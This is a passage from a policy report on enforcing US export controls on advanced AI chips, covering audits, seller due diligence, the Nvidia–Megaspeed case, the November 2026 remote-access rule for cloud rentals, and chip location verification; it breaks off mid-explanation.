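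Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. That is 840 inspections a year per million chips, nearly half the number of checks BIS made on all goods in fiscal year 2025. They would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 an inspection and $2.50 a chip. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme, though Grunewald considers this estimate highly uncertain.

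The 95 percent figure depends on auditors visiting large sites more often. In the earlier example, where 1,000 sites each hold the same number of chips, 70 random visits a month would detect a given diversion within six months only about 35 percent of the time. Large data centres make the task easier because one visit covers thousands of chips. But smugglers could keep their chips at small sites, which auditors would visit least often, so auditors would need to consider risk as well as size when choosing sites.

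The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a diversion may lose that client and scare off others. Competition should make audits cheaper, as Grunewald hopes, but it could also reward the auditors who ask the fewest questions. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case suggests that this danger is real.

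Under the proposal, BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise a firm for not carrying it out. This would deter auditors from skipping visits, but not from ignoring violations they find. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all importers pay into. It could also repeat some audits without warning. Repeating 5 percent would take 42 visits a year per million chips, which BIS could manage with its present staff. Private auditors look like the most realistic way to inspect sites regularly if BIS adopts these safeguards. Otherwise, it might receive hundreds of favourable reports that it had no reason to trust.

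### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that US officials had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they considered likely to be diverted to China. The trackers were usually in the packaging, and in one case inside the servers.

A tracker can show investigators a route that no document records, including the warehouse where smugglers change the labels. This gives them evidence while the goods are still moving. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025) criticised American enforcement for concentrating on past violations.

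Hidden trackers suit shipments that officials already suspect. Someone has to reach the goods before they leave, hide the device and monitor its signal, and the battery eventually runs out. Tracking all 125,000 servers in the earlier example this way would take far more people than BIS has. It would also make the method widely known, so smugglers would know to search the boxes. Repacking the goods, as alleged in the Super Micro case, would leave behind any tracker hidden in the packaging.

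## What must manufacturers, server builders and distributors check?

US officials inspect few exported chips, so the controls depend mostly on sellers turning away the wrong buyers. Where a sale needs no licence, the seller's check may be the only one before the chips leave. This applies to every company in the supply chain, from Nvidia to the smallest reseller.

### Steps before a sale

A seller first classifies the product. This is easiest for the manufacturer, which knows the chip's speed and silicon area. A server builder has to work out whether its machine falls under 4A090 or one of the ".z" entries. Distributors and resellers can start from the classification their supplier gives them.

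The seller then compares the names in the deal with US government lists, such as the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. Software can do this quickly, but it won't flag a new front company. The seller also has to find out who owns the buyer, because a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is. Avellar and Grunewald report that exporters mostly collect basic details, such as the buyer's address, declared affiliations and financial statements, and only sometimes check them against a business register.

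Many sellers also ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer says who will use the chips, where and for what. The seller should follow up any red flag before shipping the chips, and keep a record of the answers. The law requires some of these steps, and others are only advice.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Classify the product and obtain any licence it needs | Law |
| Stop a sale on learning that a violation has occurred or is about to occur | Law |
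| Don't deliberately avoid facts about the buyer | Law, through the definition of knowledge |
| File export declarations where necessary and keep records for five years | Law |
| Screen names against government lists | Advice, but supplying a listed organisation without a required licence is a violation |
| Check the buyer's age, owners and line of business | Advice |
| Obtain an end-user certification | Advice, unless a licence or other rule requires it |
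| Obtain a data centre's written statement that it can run the servers | Advice |
| Visit the data centre or send an auditor | Advice |

Skipping a recommended step does not in itself break the law. But if the buyer then diverts the chips, officials can use the omission as evidence that the seller avoided learning the facts.

### The guidance of May 2025

Most of the advice on AI chips comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which BIS issued on 13 May as it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Arnold & Porter infers in *Rescind and Replace* (2025) that the administration wanted companies to check more carefully voluntarily, under threat of tougher enforcement.

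BIS lists 11 red flags:

- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer received some before then, but its purchases have risen significantly since.
- The customer gives only a residential address for an order too large for personal use.
- The customer or delivery company has almost no online presence, or there are suspicious differences between its English website and the version in another language.
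- The seller doesn't know where the chips will end up, or can't establish whether the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The named recipient, such as a freight forwarder or bank, has no business reason to receive many AI chips.
- The customer's address matches or resembles that of an organisation on a US restricted-party list.
- The reported end user has no premises of its own and uses, for example, a law office or virtual office.
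- The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
- The data centre can't or won't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- A cloud company can't or won't confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China.

The first two signs fit almost every growing customer, including most legitimate cloud companies, because demand for AI chips has grown enormously since October 2022. A company either bought no advanced chips before then or bought some and now probably buys many more. The signs about the parent company, the installation address and the power supply are more useful, because a seller can check them with somebody other than the buyer.

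BIS recommends that sellers take seven steps with new customers. The seller should check when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It should tell the customer which destinations need a licence, and obtain a certification that names every party and the intended use. It should also get a written statement from the data centre, ideally confirmed by a visit or an independent auditor. It should look more closely at any data centre with more than 10 megawatts of power for such servers, which is enough to run about 1,000 eight-chip H100 machines, not counting the power for cooling.

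BIS also suggests that sellers ask any customer planning to resell the chips to name the next buyer. The customer would promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same obligations on to its own customers. A refusal to answer may also be a red flag.

Two prosecutions show that basic checks on a customer can reveal warning signs. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips for China, although it had no legitimate role in the chip industry, according to Morrison Foerster. In an earlier case, prosecutors said the Californian company ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after the chip controls began. ALX allegedly described controlled chips as low-technology goods and named freight forwarders as the final recipients. It also took payments from companies that were not receiving the chips, which its bank was better placed to notice than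 its suppliers.

### Who is liable after a resale?

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which knowingly sells them to a front company for a prohibited Chinese buyer. The reseller is liable, even if it is foreign. Nvidia and the distributor are not liable for the reseller's diversion unless they also knew of it or should have realised it from the facts they had.

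A manufacturer can't avoid this by deliberately staying uninformed. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. That instruction could itself help prove the company's knowledge.

BIS's 2025 guidance made it harder for a company to claim that it didn't realise an unfinished data centre was a warning sign. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the guidance documents are not regulations, but they "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community". Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* likewise concludes that BIS used the knowledge standard to raise its expectations of sellers. Officials still have to prove what the company knew about the particular sale.

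BIS can remove the doubt by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a specific customer. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List without showing that the company broke any rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares the threat of being listed to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings outside American jurisdiction.

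### Does the standard reward asking too little?

Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips went. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it billed 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but sent less than 2 percent of its shipments there. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. This arrangement is common and lawful. The shipping figure shows that Nvidia recorded at least the first destination of its chips, but that is weak evidence of who the final user was.

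A simple model shows what a seller gains by asking. It assumes that the seller cares only about money, and that a check which finds nothing protects it from liability. The symbols are:

- *m*: the seller's profit on the order
- *p*: the chance that the buyer intends to divert the chips
- *c*: the cost of a check
- *d*: the chance that the check exposes a diverting buyer, in which case the seller loses the sale
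- *q*: the chance that, after a diversion with no check, officials catch it and prove that the seller avoided the facts
- *F*: the penalty

Checking is then worthwhile if:

*qF* > *dm* + *c* ÷ *p*

Suppose an order would earn $1 million in profit, a check costs $3,000, and *p* and *q* are both 5 percent. If the check would expose 80 percent of diverting buyers, checking is profitable only when the penalty exceeds $17.2 million. If it would expose only 10 percent, the penalty needs to exceed only $3.2 million. A seller interested only in profit would therefore prefer a check that creates a record but rarely exposes a diverting buyer.

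The standard discourages sellers from asking no questions, but it gives them little reason to ask good ones. The model overstates this problem where officials can show that a seller ignored an obvious red flag, because a poor check then gives no protection. A company as prominent as Nvidia also risks political trouble on top of any fine.

Making certain checks compulsory would give sellers a stronger reason to do them, since officials would only have to show that a seller had not. Avellar and Grunewald propose deeper checks for high-risk sales, covering the buyer's owners, directors and sites. The seller would send BIS a signed form, and accredited auditors could review the seller's checks. BIS might require a report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year, then use shipping records to find customers who had not been reported. Avellar and Grunewald rate these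 checks as only moderately effective. A sophisticated buyer can hide its owners, and a check before the sale can't reveal what happens afterwards.

### Megaspeed's purchases and owners

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that separated from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023, should have been an obvious candidate for close checks. Its new Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of advanced Nvidia products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office in October 2025 put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales the year before.

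Megaspeed bought most of that $2 billion of Nvidia hardware from the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions for aiding China's military, according to a summary of the investigation in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Inspur's subsidiary therefore had the first duty to check the buyer. Nvidia's duty depended on what it knew about the resale, though it could hardly have overlooked a customer this large.

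Megaspeed's ownership could decide whether the sales were lawful. If its ultimate parent was in China, shipments from November 2023 needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. World Trade Scanner reports that Nvidia considered Megaspeed a non-Chinese company, and that 7Road had state-backed investors. Cotton's letter calls 7Road "government-owned". Tom's Hardware describes links to shell companies in Shanghai, while C4ADS says only that the owners may have ties to China. These accounts are good reason to investigate Megaspeed's ultimate parent, but they don't establish which company it is.

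Other warning signs were easier to see. The New York Times found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg found that the company had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity seemed to justify. The 136,000 chips it reportedly imported would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. At 10 kilowatts each, the servers would need about 170 megawatts, not counting cooling, so a seller could have asked which data centres had that much power.

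Megaspeed made many of its purchases before BIS published its 2025 list of red flags. But BIS had already told sellers in older guidance to question orders that didn't fit the buyer's needs.

### What did Nvidia and the government know?

The first known official concerns date from 2024, when the Commerce Department, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026), opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity. Late that year, BIS inspectors reportedly visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site and found servers that should have been running still in sealed shipping crates (Tom's Hardware). A new data centre may have some unopened boxes, but a large stock of idle servers is a warning sign, as it was in the Super Micro case.

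It is less clear when Nvidia should have become suspicious. The joint statement says that in May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers US authorities had sought Megaspeed-related records in late 2024. Super Micro says it began blocking Megaspeed in February 2025, about four months before Nvidia did.

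A request for records doesn't prove that a customer is diverting chips, but it is a strong reason to ask more questions. Nvidia's legal position may depend on what it learned and what it kept selling between that first request and the June block.

Nvidia's defence is that nobody formally told it to stop. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without an "is informed" letter or an Entity List designation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not share its concerns with Nvidia. Investigators sometimes keep quiet to avoid warning a suspect. But if they saw servers in crates and did not tell the seller, the seller could still approve the next order.

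Nvidia says it did due diligence and found no evidence of diversion, but it is harder to establish what it checked before the sales. The House committee's Republican majority interviewed Jensen Huang for 11 hours on 1 December 2026 and said he could not recall or did not know what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials had identified gaps in Nvidia's checks.

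### Official action and unproven claims

In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In early 2026 Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). This suggests that nobody had installed the hardware there, but it doesn't show where the hardware was.

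How the Justice Department came to lead the case is in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account of the Commerce Department's inquiry. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) notes that this account rests largely on unnamed officials. It also reports that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request, which would be an ordinary reason to stop. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

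The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). In the rule, the department named seven companies, citing a significant risk that they were diverting advanced chips or would do so. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that diversion occurred. The companies now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse one.

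Two weeks later, prosecutors linked Megaspeed to diverted servers in the superseding indictment in the Super Micro case, but they have yet to prove this. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

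Jensen Huang's description of Megaspeed became more cautious within two days. In his prepared statement for the House interview on 1 December, he said Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his statement for the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He promised to keep investigating and to cooperate with the government.

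He also told the Senate he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Even if this is true, it would not show that Nvidia complied with the law, because the knowledge standard is broader than belief. To prove that Nvidia had knowledge, officials would need to show what its staff saw and how they responded.

Senators also questioned Jensen Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He denied giving her confidential information. Whether or not the relationship affected any sale, Nvidia's staff would have found it harder to refuse a customer with a personal connection to their chief executive. Someone outside his chain of command should have reviewed the account.

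The committee is also examining the government's conduct. It authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia has created the senior posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The company's chief security officer will report directly to Jensen Huang. Nvidia has also developed Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggling.

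The board committee could be the most useful of these changes, because directors can question a sale that the chief executive supports. In his written statement, Jensen Huang did not say whether the compliance officer could block an order or would report to the board. The Super Micro allegations suggest that appointing a compliance officer achieves little unless the officer can refuse a sale.

Jensen Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex, and that industry and government have to work together. He is right about a small reseller several sales away from Nvidia, whose customers Nvidia may never meet. His defence is weaker for Megaspeed, which was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia could ask such a customer for details of its owners, sites and power contracts, and stop supplying it if the answers were poor.

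### Large manufacturers and small resellers

The same legal standard applies to a company with a global compliance team and to a reseller with ten employees. Avellar and Grunewald compare the costs of checks only in general terms, so estimating the relative burden requires other figures. Grunewald's earlier estimate of about $3,000 per inspection is a rough guide, although a single trip abroad could cost more.

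For a reseller selling one $250,000 server, a $3,000 visit costs 1.2 percent of the price, or almost a quarter of the profit if the reseller's profit margin is 5 percent. For the alleged $170 million order of 750 servers, visiting a single site once would cost less than 0.002 percent of the price. A rule requiring a visit for every sale would therefore push small sellers out of the market or encourage them to do the cheapest visit possible.

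Nvidia can spread the cost of ownership databases and investigators over billions of dollars of sales, but it depends on distributors and resellers for information about the many buyers it doesn't sell to directly. A small reseller has fewer customers and may know them personally, but may have nobody who can trace a customer's parent company across several countries.

Large distributors could do part of this work. Before releasing restricted chips to a reseller, they could ask who the final customer is and where the chips will be installed. They could then check both once for all the resellers that supply that customer. Resellers might resist, because a distributor that knows who their customers are could try to sell to those customers directly. An accredited auditor could hold the names instead and tell the distributor only whether the customer had passed.

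## Do the rules reach Chinese companies that use chips in other countries?

A Chinese company can use AI chips abroad in two ways. It can set up a subsidiary, for example in Malaysia, that buys chips for its own data centre. Or it can rent chips from a foreign cloud company and use them over the internet from Beijing. The chips do not have to enter China in either case, so an inspector who checks only their location may find nothing wrong.

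Export law handles the first case fairly easily, because the chip is sold to a Chinese-owned buyer and BIS can require a licence for the sale. In the second case, the chip stays with its owner, and the Chinese customer receives only the results of the chip's calculations.

### Chinese-owned buyers

In May 2026, people in Washington began arguing over whether the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent was still in force.

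The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement for some chips from one part of the EAR to another, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it didn't publish replacement text. Compliance staff at distributors and server assemblers began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Tech Times reports that Chinese technology companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere bought or received advanced chips during this period, but gives no numbers.

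On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. Two days later BIS issued guidance in reply, saying that companies "must continue to obtain" a licence before supplying any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The word "continue" reflected BIS's position that the law had not changed.

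NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* contradicts BIS's view that the 2023 requirement remained fully in force. It says the Commerce Department created a gap in May 2025 and left it open for a year. A legal analysis on Mondaq supports BIS. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) takes a position in between, describing an ambiguity that the guidance resolved. Trump administration officials argued about the question among themselves, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tech Times. The Tech Times article says the gap may have lasted nearly 18 months, but only about a year passed between the two announcements.

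BIS has the better legal argument. Announcing that a regulation won't be enforced does not repeal it, and a Chinese subsidiary needed a licence to buy the most powerful chips under both the old text, which required one because of the parent company, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which required one for every country. Still, a company accused over a sale from that year could point out that government officials had disagreed about the law. That would make it hard to prove that the company broke the rules on purpose, which a criminal case requires.

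NTD notes that the guidance did not make data centres stop using chips they already had, and it did not cut off servicing. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's legal position that the licence requirement never lapsed. If it never lapsed, suppliers who delivered those chips without a licence broke the law, and General Prohibition 10 would bar anyone who knew this from servicing the chips. BIS seems to have cared more about stopping new sales than about undoing old ones.

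### Why export law fits rentals poorly

BIS can require a licence before chips move to another country or change hands, but renting them out may involve neither. A customer in Shanghai can send a program and data to a server in Malaysia, which runs the program and returns the results. An hour later, a bank in Kuala Lumpur may be using the same chips.

According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS long treated rented computing power as outside the EAR, and it treated software similarly. Letting foreigners use a program on an American server didn't count as exporting it, provided they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

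For AI, it makes little practical difference whether a developer owns the chips or only uses them. A model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on the developer's own, and the developer can download it when training ends. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but BIS never enforced that part either and removed it in November 2026. A control on rentals therefore has to work before or during training.

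For the United States, one advantage of rented chips over smuggled ones is that the owner can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas US officials cannot recover a server that has been smuggled into China. A Chinese developer that depends on rented chips also risks losing them halfway through a training run. This is an argument for allowing some rentals under supervision, but only if the owner knows who the customer is and is willing to cut off access.

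### The policy statement of May 2025

BIS first tried to deal with rented AI computing through rules it already had. On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued a policy statement about cloud companies that train AI models for customers headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) calls this a quiet expansion of the "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item if the supplier knows it is for a dangerous use, in this case military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

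In the statement, BIS warned cloud companies that Chinese customers might be training models for these purposes. BIS could then more easily argue that a company that ignored the warning had knowledge of a violation. Chip sellers also had reason to ask what their cloud customers did, because the controls could apply to chip sales too.

But the statement didn't restrict most ordinary cloud rentals. A Chinese company training a chatbot or a shopping assistant has no obvious link to weapons, and a cloud company would rarely have evidence of one. The same model might later help a military planner, but the cloud company can't easily know that when the customer signs the contract.

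### The Remote Access Security Act

In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, tried to settle the matter by introducing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. By mid-November 2026 the bill had passed the House but not become law.

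With such a law, BIS could regulate the rental itself. At present it has to regulate the chip and make the licence depend on who will use it. That approach is easier to challenge, especially because BIS said for many years that remote computing was outside its rules. Nvidia supports legislation to put the November 2026 rule on a firmer legal basis, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to verify the location* (2026).

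The AI Overwatch Act would limit sales of Blackwell chips. On 8 December 2026, it was in the House text of the defence bill but was not yet law. A limit on sales does not by itself stop a foreign cloud company from renting out chips it lawfully owns.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its remote-access rule without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. However, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. It is an interim final rule, so it applies now, but BIS may revise it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

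Under the main provision, § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS doesn't have to show any military purpose. It will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

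A "large amount" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). In H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost roughly $24 million and draw just under a megawatt, not counting cooling. With the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

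A Chinese company could still train a useful model within this limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with a slower connection to other chips. At that rate, 757 chips would need about five months to do the same training. Leading developers now use far more computing power, so the limit would slow a Chinese company that wanted to match them.

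TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. A customer that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the limit with about 6.6 million hours of chip time, while one that rents 1,600 for a week exceeds it with about 270,000 hours. A limit on total hours would better match the computing that training requires, but suppliers would have to predict how long each customer would stay.

A cloud company can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit covers all such customers together, a cloud company could exceed it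 with ten small Chinese customers.

#### Chips already in place

The rule also applies when a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts serving a large Chinese one. BIS says that the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then get a licence. BIS applies a law about goods to this service through the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within a foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. Rentals below the threshold mostly remain outside the rules.

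Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to keep buying American chips, because it will need new models every few years to stay competitive. It matters less to a company set up to serve one Chinese customer until its chips wear out.

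BIS may find it harder to punish anyone for rentals that took place before the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments as "contestable". A cloud company that relied on BIS's published view of remote computing would have a good defence, at least if it had no reason to suspect a link to weapons or military intelligence.

#### Which countries and companies the rule covers

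The control on rentals applies to data centres in any foreign country, whoever owns them. The exemption for American-owned companies in Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries doesn't extend to rentals, so the control covers an American cloud company that serves a large Chinese customer from Malaysia. Chips inside the United States appear to be outside the rule, because nobody exports them. If so, a Chinese company could lose access to a data centre in Malaysia but lawfully rent the same type of chip in Texas, where American officials could at least inspect the records more easily.

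A server builder that knows about the prohibited use can't avoid the rule by putting the chips into a machine made mostly of foreign parts. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual *de minimis* exemption for goods with little American content does not apply when the supplier has that knowledge.

BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under the export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's ministries responded that they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

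The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user. BIS argues that these do not pose the same security threat. But the same chips can also train a language model, so how well the exemption works depends on how well a cloud company can tell which one its customer is building.

### What a cloud company can see

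Tang reports that overseas data centres must identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries. BIS requires "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. How much a cloud company can learn depends on what it asks and the kind of service it sells.

| Question | What the cloud company can see | How the customer can mislead it |
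|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Registration documents, contacts and payments | Use a shell company and a local bank account |
| Who owns it? | Company registers and the customer's own statements | Use nominees, who hold shares for somebody else |
| Where are the users? | The network addresses they connect from | Connect through a server in another country |
| What are the chips doing? | Hours, power use and network traffic | Encrypt the data and misdescribe the project |
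| Does anyone else use them? | The accounts that log in | Share an account or resell access |

The users' location matters least legally, because the rule depends on the company's headquarters and ultimate parent. An engineer logging in from Singapore may work for a Beijing company, and one in Shanghai may work for an American bank. A network address is a reason to investigate a customer, but it doesn't show whether the rule applies.

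The workload is harder to see. Some cloud companies run the software for their customers, so they know which models the customers use. Others rent out bare machines and have no routine access to the software their customers install. They can still measure how heavily the chips are being used. Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy for days or weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load tends to rise and fall with the number of people using it.

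Such patterns can help distinguish training from everyday use. They are much less reliable for telling a recommender from a language model, because both can involve long training runs on many chips. A cloud company that wants to rely on the exemption would need to see more, such as the customer's code or the finished product. Customers will resist sharing these, some for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets or their users' privacy.

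The threshold at least keeps the number of customers small. Anyone renting more than 757 H100s probably spends millions of dollars a year, so a cloud company can afford to visit the customer's office and pay for a proper search of its owners. A list of intended cloud customers, like the one the Bureau of Industry and Security requires for H200 licences, helps only if the customers give their real names.

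### A rental through a shell company

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to use 2,000 H100s. Their combined TPP is about 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the limit. The company pays an acquaintance in Singapore to register a new firm, which rents the chips from a Japanese cloud company. The cloud company orders 250 servers from a reseller to fulfil the contract. Japan is not on the list of countries for which chips need a licence, so the remote-access control is the main obstacle.

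The Singaporean firm has no Chinese parent on paper. But the rule covers indirect access, and computing power provided "for" a Chinese company as well as to one. The reseller needs a licence if it knows who is behind the firm. If it doesn't know and had no reason to know, it can ship the servers lawfully.

Most of the reseller's usual checks would find nothing wrong, because the Japanese company is real, its data centre has enough electricity, and the servers will stay there. The reseller also has to ask who will use the 2,000 new chips. If the user is a month-old firm with no staff or products, that is a red flag the reseller has to resolve before it ships anything.

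The cloud company is in a better position to find out. It can ask the firm what it is building, who its engineers are and where its money comes from. A payment from Hong Kong or a director who can't describe the project would be a good reason to stop. Some clues would be useless. For example, the engineers' working hours would look normal because Singapore and Beijing share a time zone.

The table shows each company's duties. Both remain responsible for what they know, so neither can rely entirely on the other's checks.

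| Situation | Chip seller | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Checks the cloud company, its owners and the intended use | Checks the customer and its owners |
| The seller knows of large-scale use by a Chinese company | Gets a licence before shipping | Gives the seller true information about the use |
| A large Chinese customer arrives after delivery | Takes this into account before selling more chips | Gets a licence before providing the service |
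| The service began before the rule | Checks whether the cloud company has a licence before selling more chips | Gets a licence by 17 February 2027 or stops |

If the cloud company discovers three months into the contract that a Chinese company is using more than the permitted amount, it has to stop or get a licence. This gives a dishonest cloud company a reason not to look, although deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge.

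More simply, the Beijing company could rent about 667 H100s from each of three unrelated cloud companies. Each would provide about 10.6 million TPP, which is below the limit, so none would need a licence under this control even if the customer used its real name. Training one model across three distant sites is slow and difficult because the chips constantly exchange data. Running a finished model for the public is much easier to split, because each site can serve different users. BIS might treat the sites as linked if the customer connected them, but no single cloud company would know about the whole arrangement.

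### Auditing rented chips

Someone who visits the Japanese data centre would find 250 working servers with the right serial numbers. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers after delivery, and its Fleet Intelligence software can help customers show BIS auditors where their chips are, according to AiSeek. Neither measure shows who is using the chips remotely.

An audit of rented chips has to start with the accounts. The auditor can compare the number of chips installed with the number in customer contracts, invoices and usage logs. If a site has 5,000 chips but its contracts cover only 3,000, the owner should be able to explain what the other 2,000 are doing. Electricity bills provide a rough check, since idle chips use far less power than busy ones. The auditor can then investigate who owns the largest customers, beginning with firms only a few months old.

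An audit would catch undisclosed customers more easily than shell companies. A shell company with a signed contract and paid invoices would pass the first step, and the result would then depend on how well the auditor could trace its owners. Megaspeed's ownership is still in dispute after investigations in several countries, so a small audit firm is unlikely to do better with a customer that has carefully hidden its parent. Foreign cloud companies may also refuse to hand over customer records, or local privacy law may forbid it. BIS could make access to those records a condition of any licence, but a data centre operator that claims to have no large Chinese customers may never apply for one.

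## Can chips report where they are, and should the law require it?

Delay-based location verification checks a chip's location remotely by timing how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back, which limits how far away the chip can be. This requires a network connection, which AI chips in working data centres normally have. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and less intrusive than a site visit. They would use it as a first check and send inspectors where the results look wrong.

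### How the check works

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a secret key stored inside the chip. The key is a long number that no other chip has. With it, the chip can produce a digital signature that others can verify but can't forge. Each check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and notes the time.
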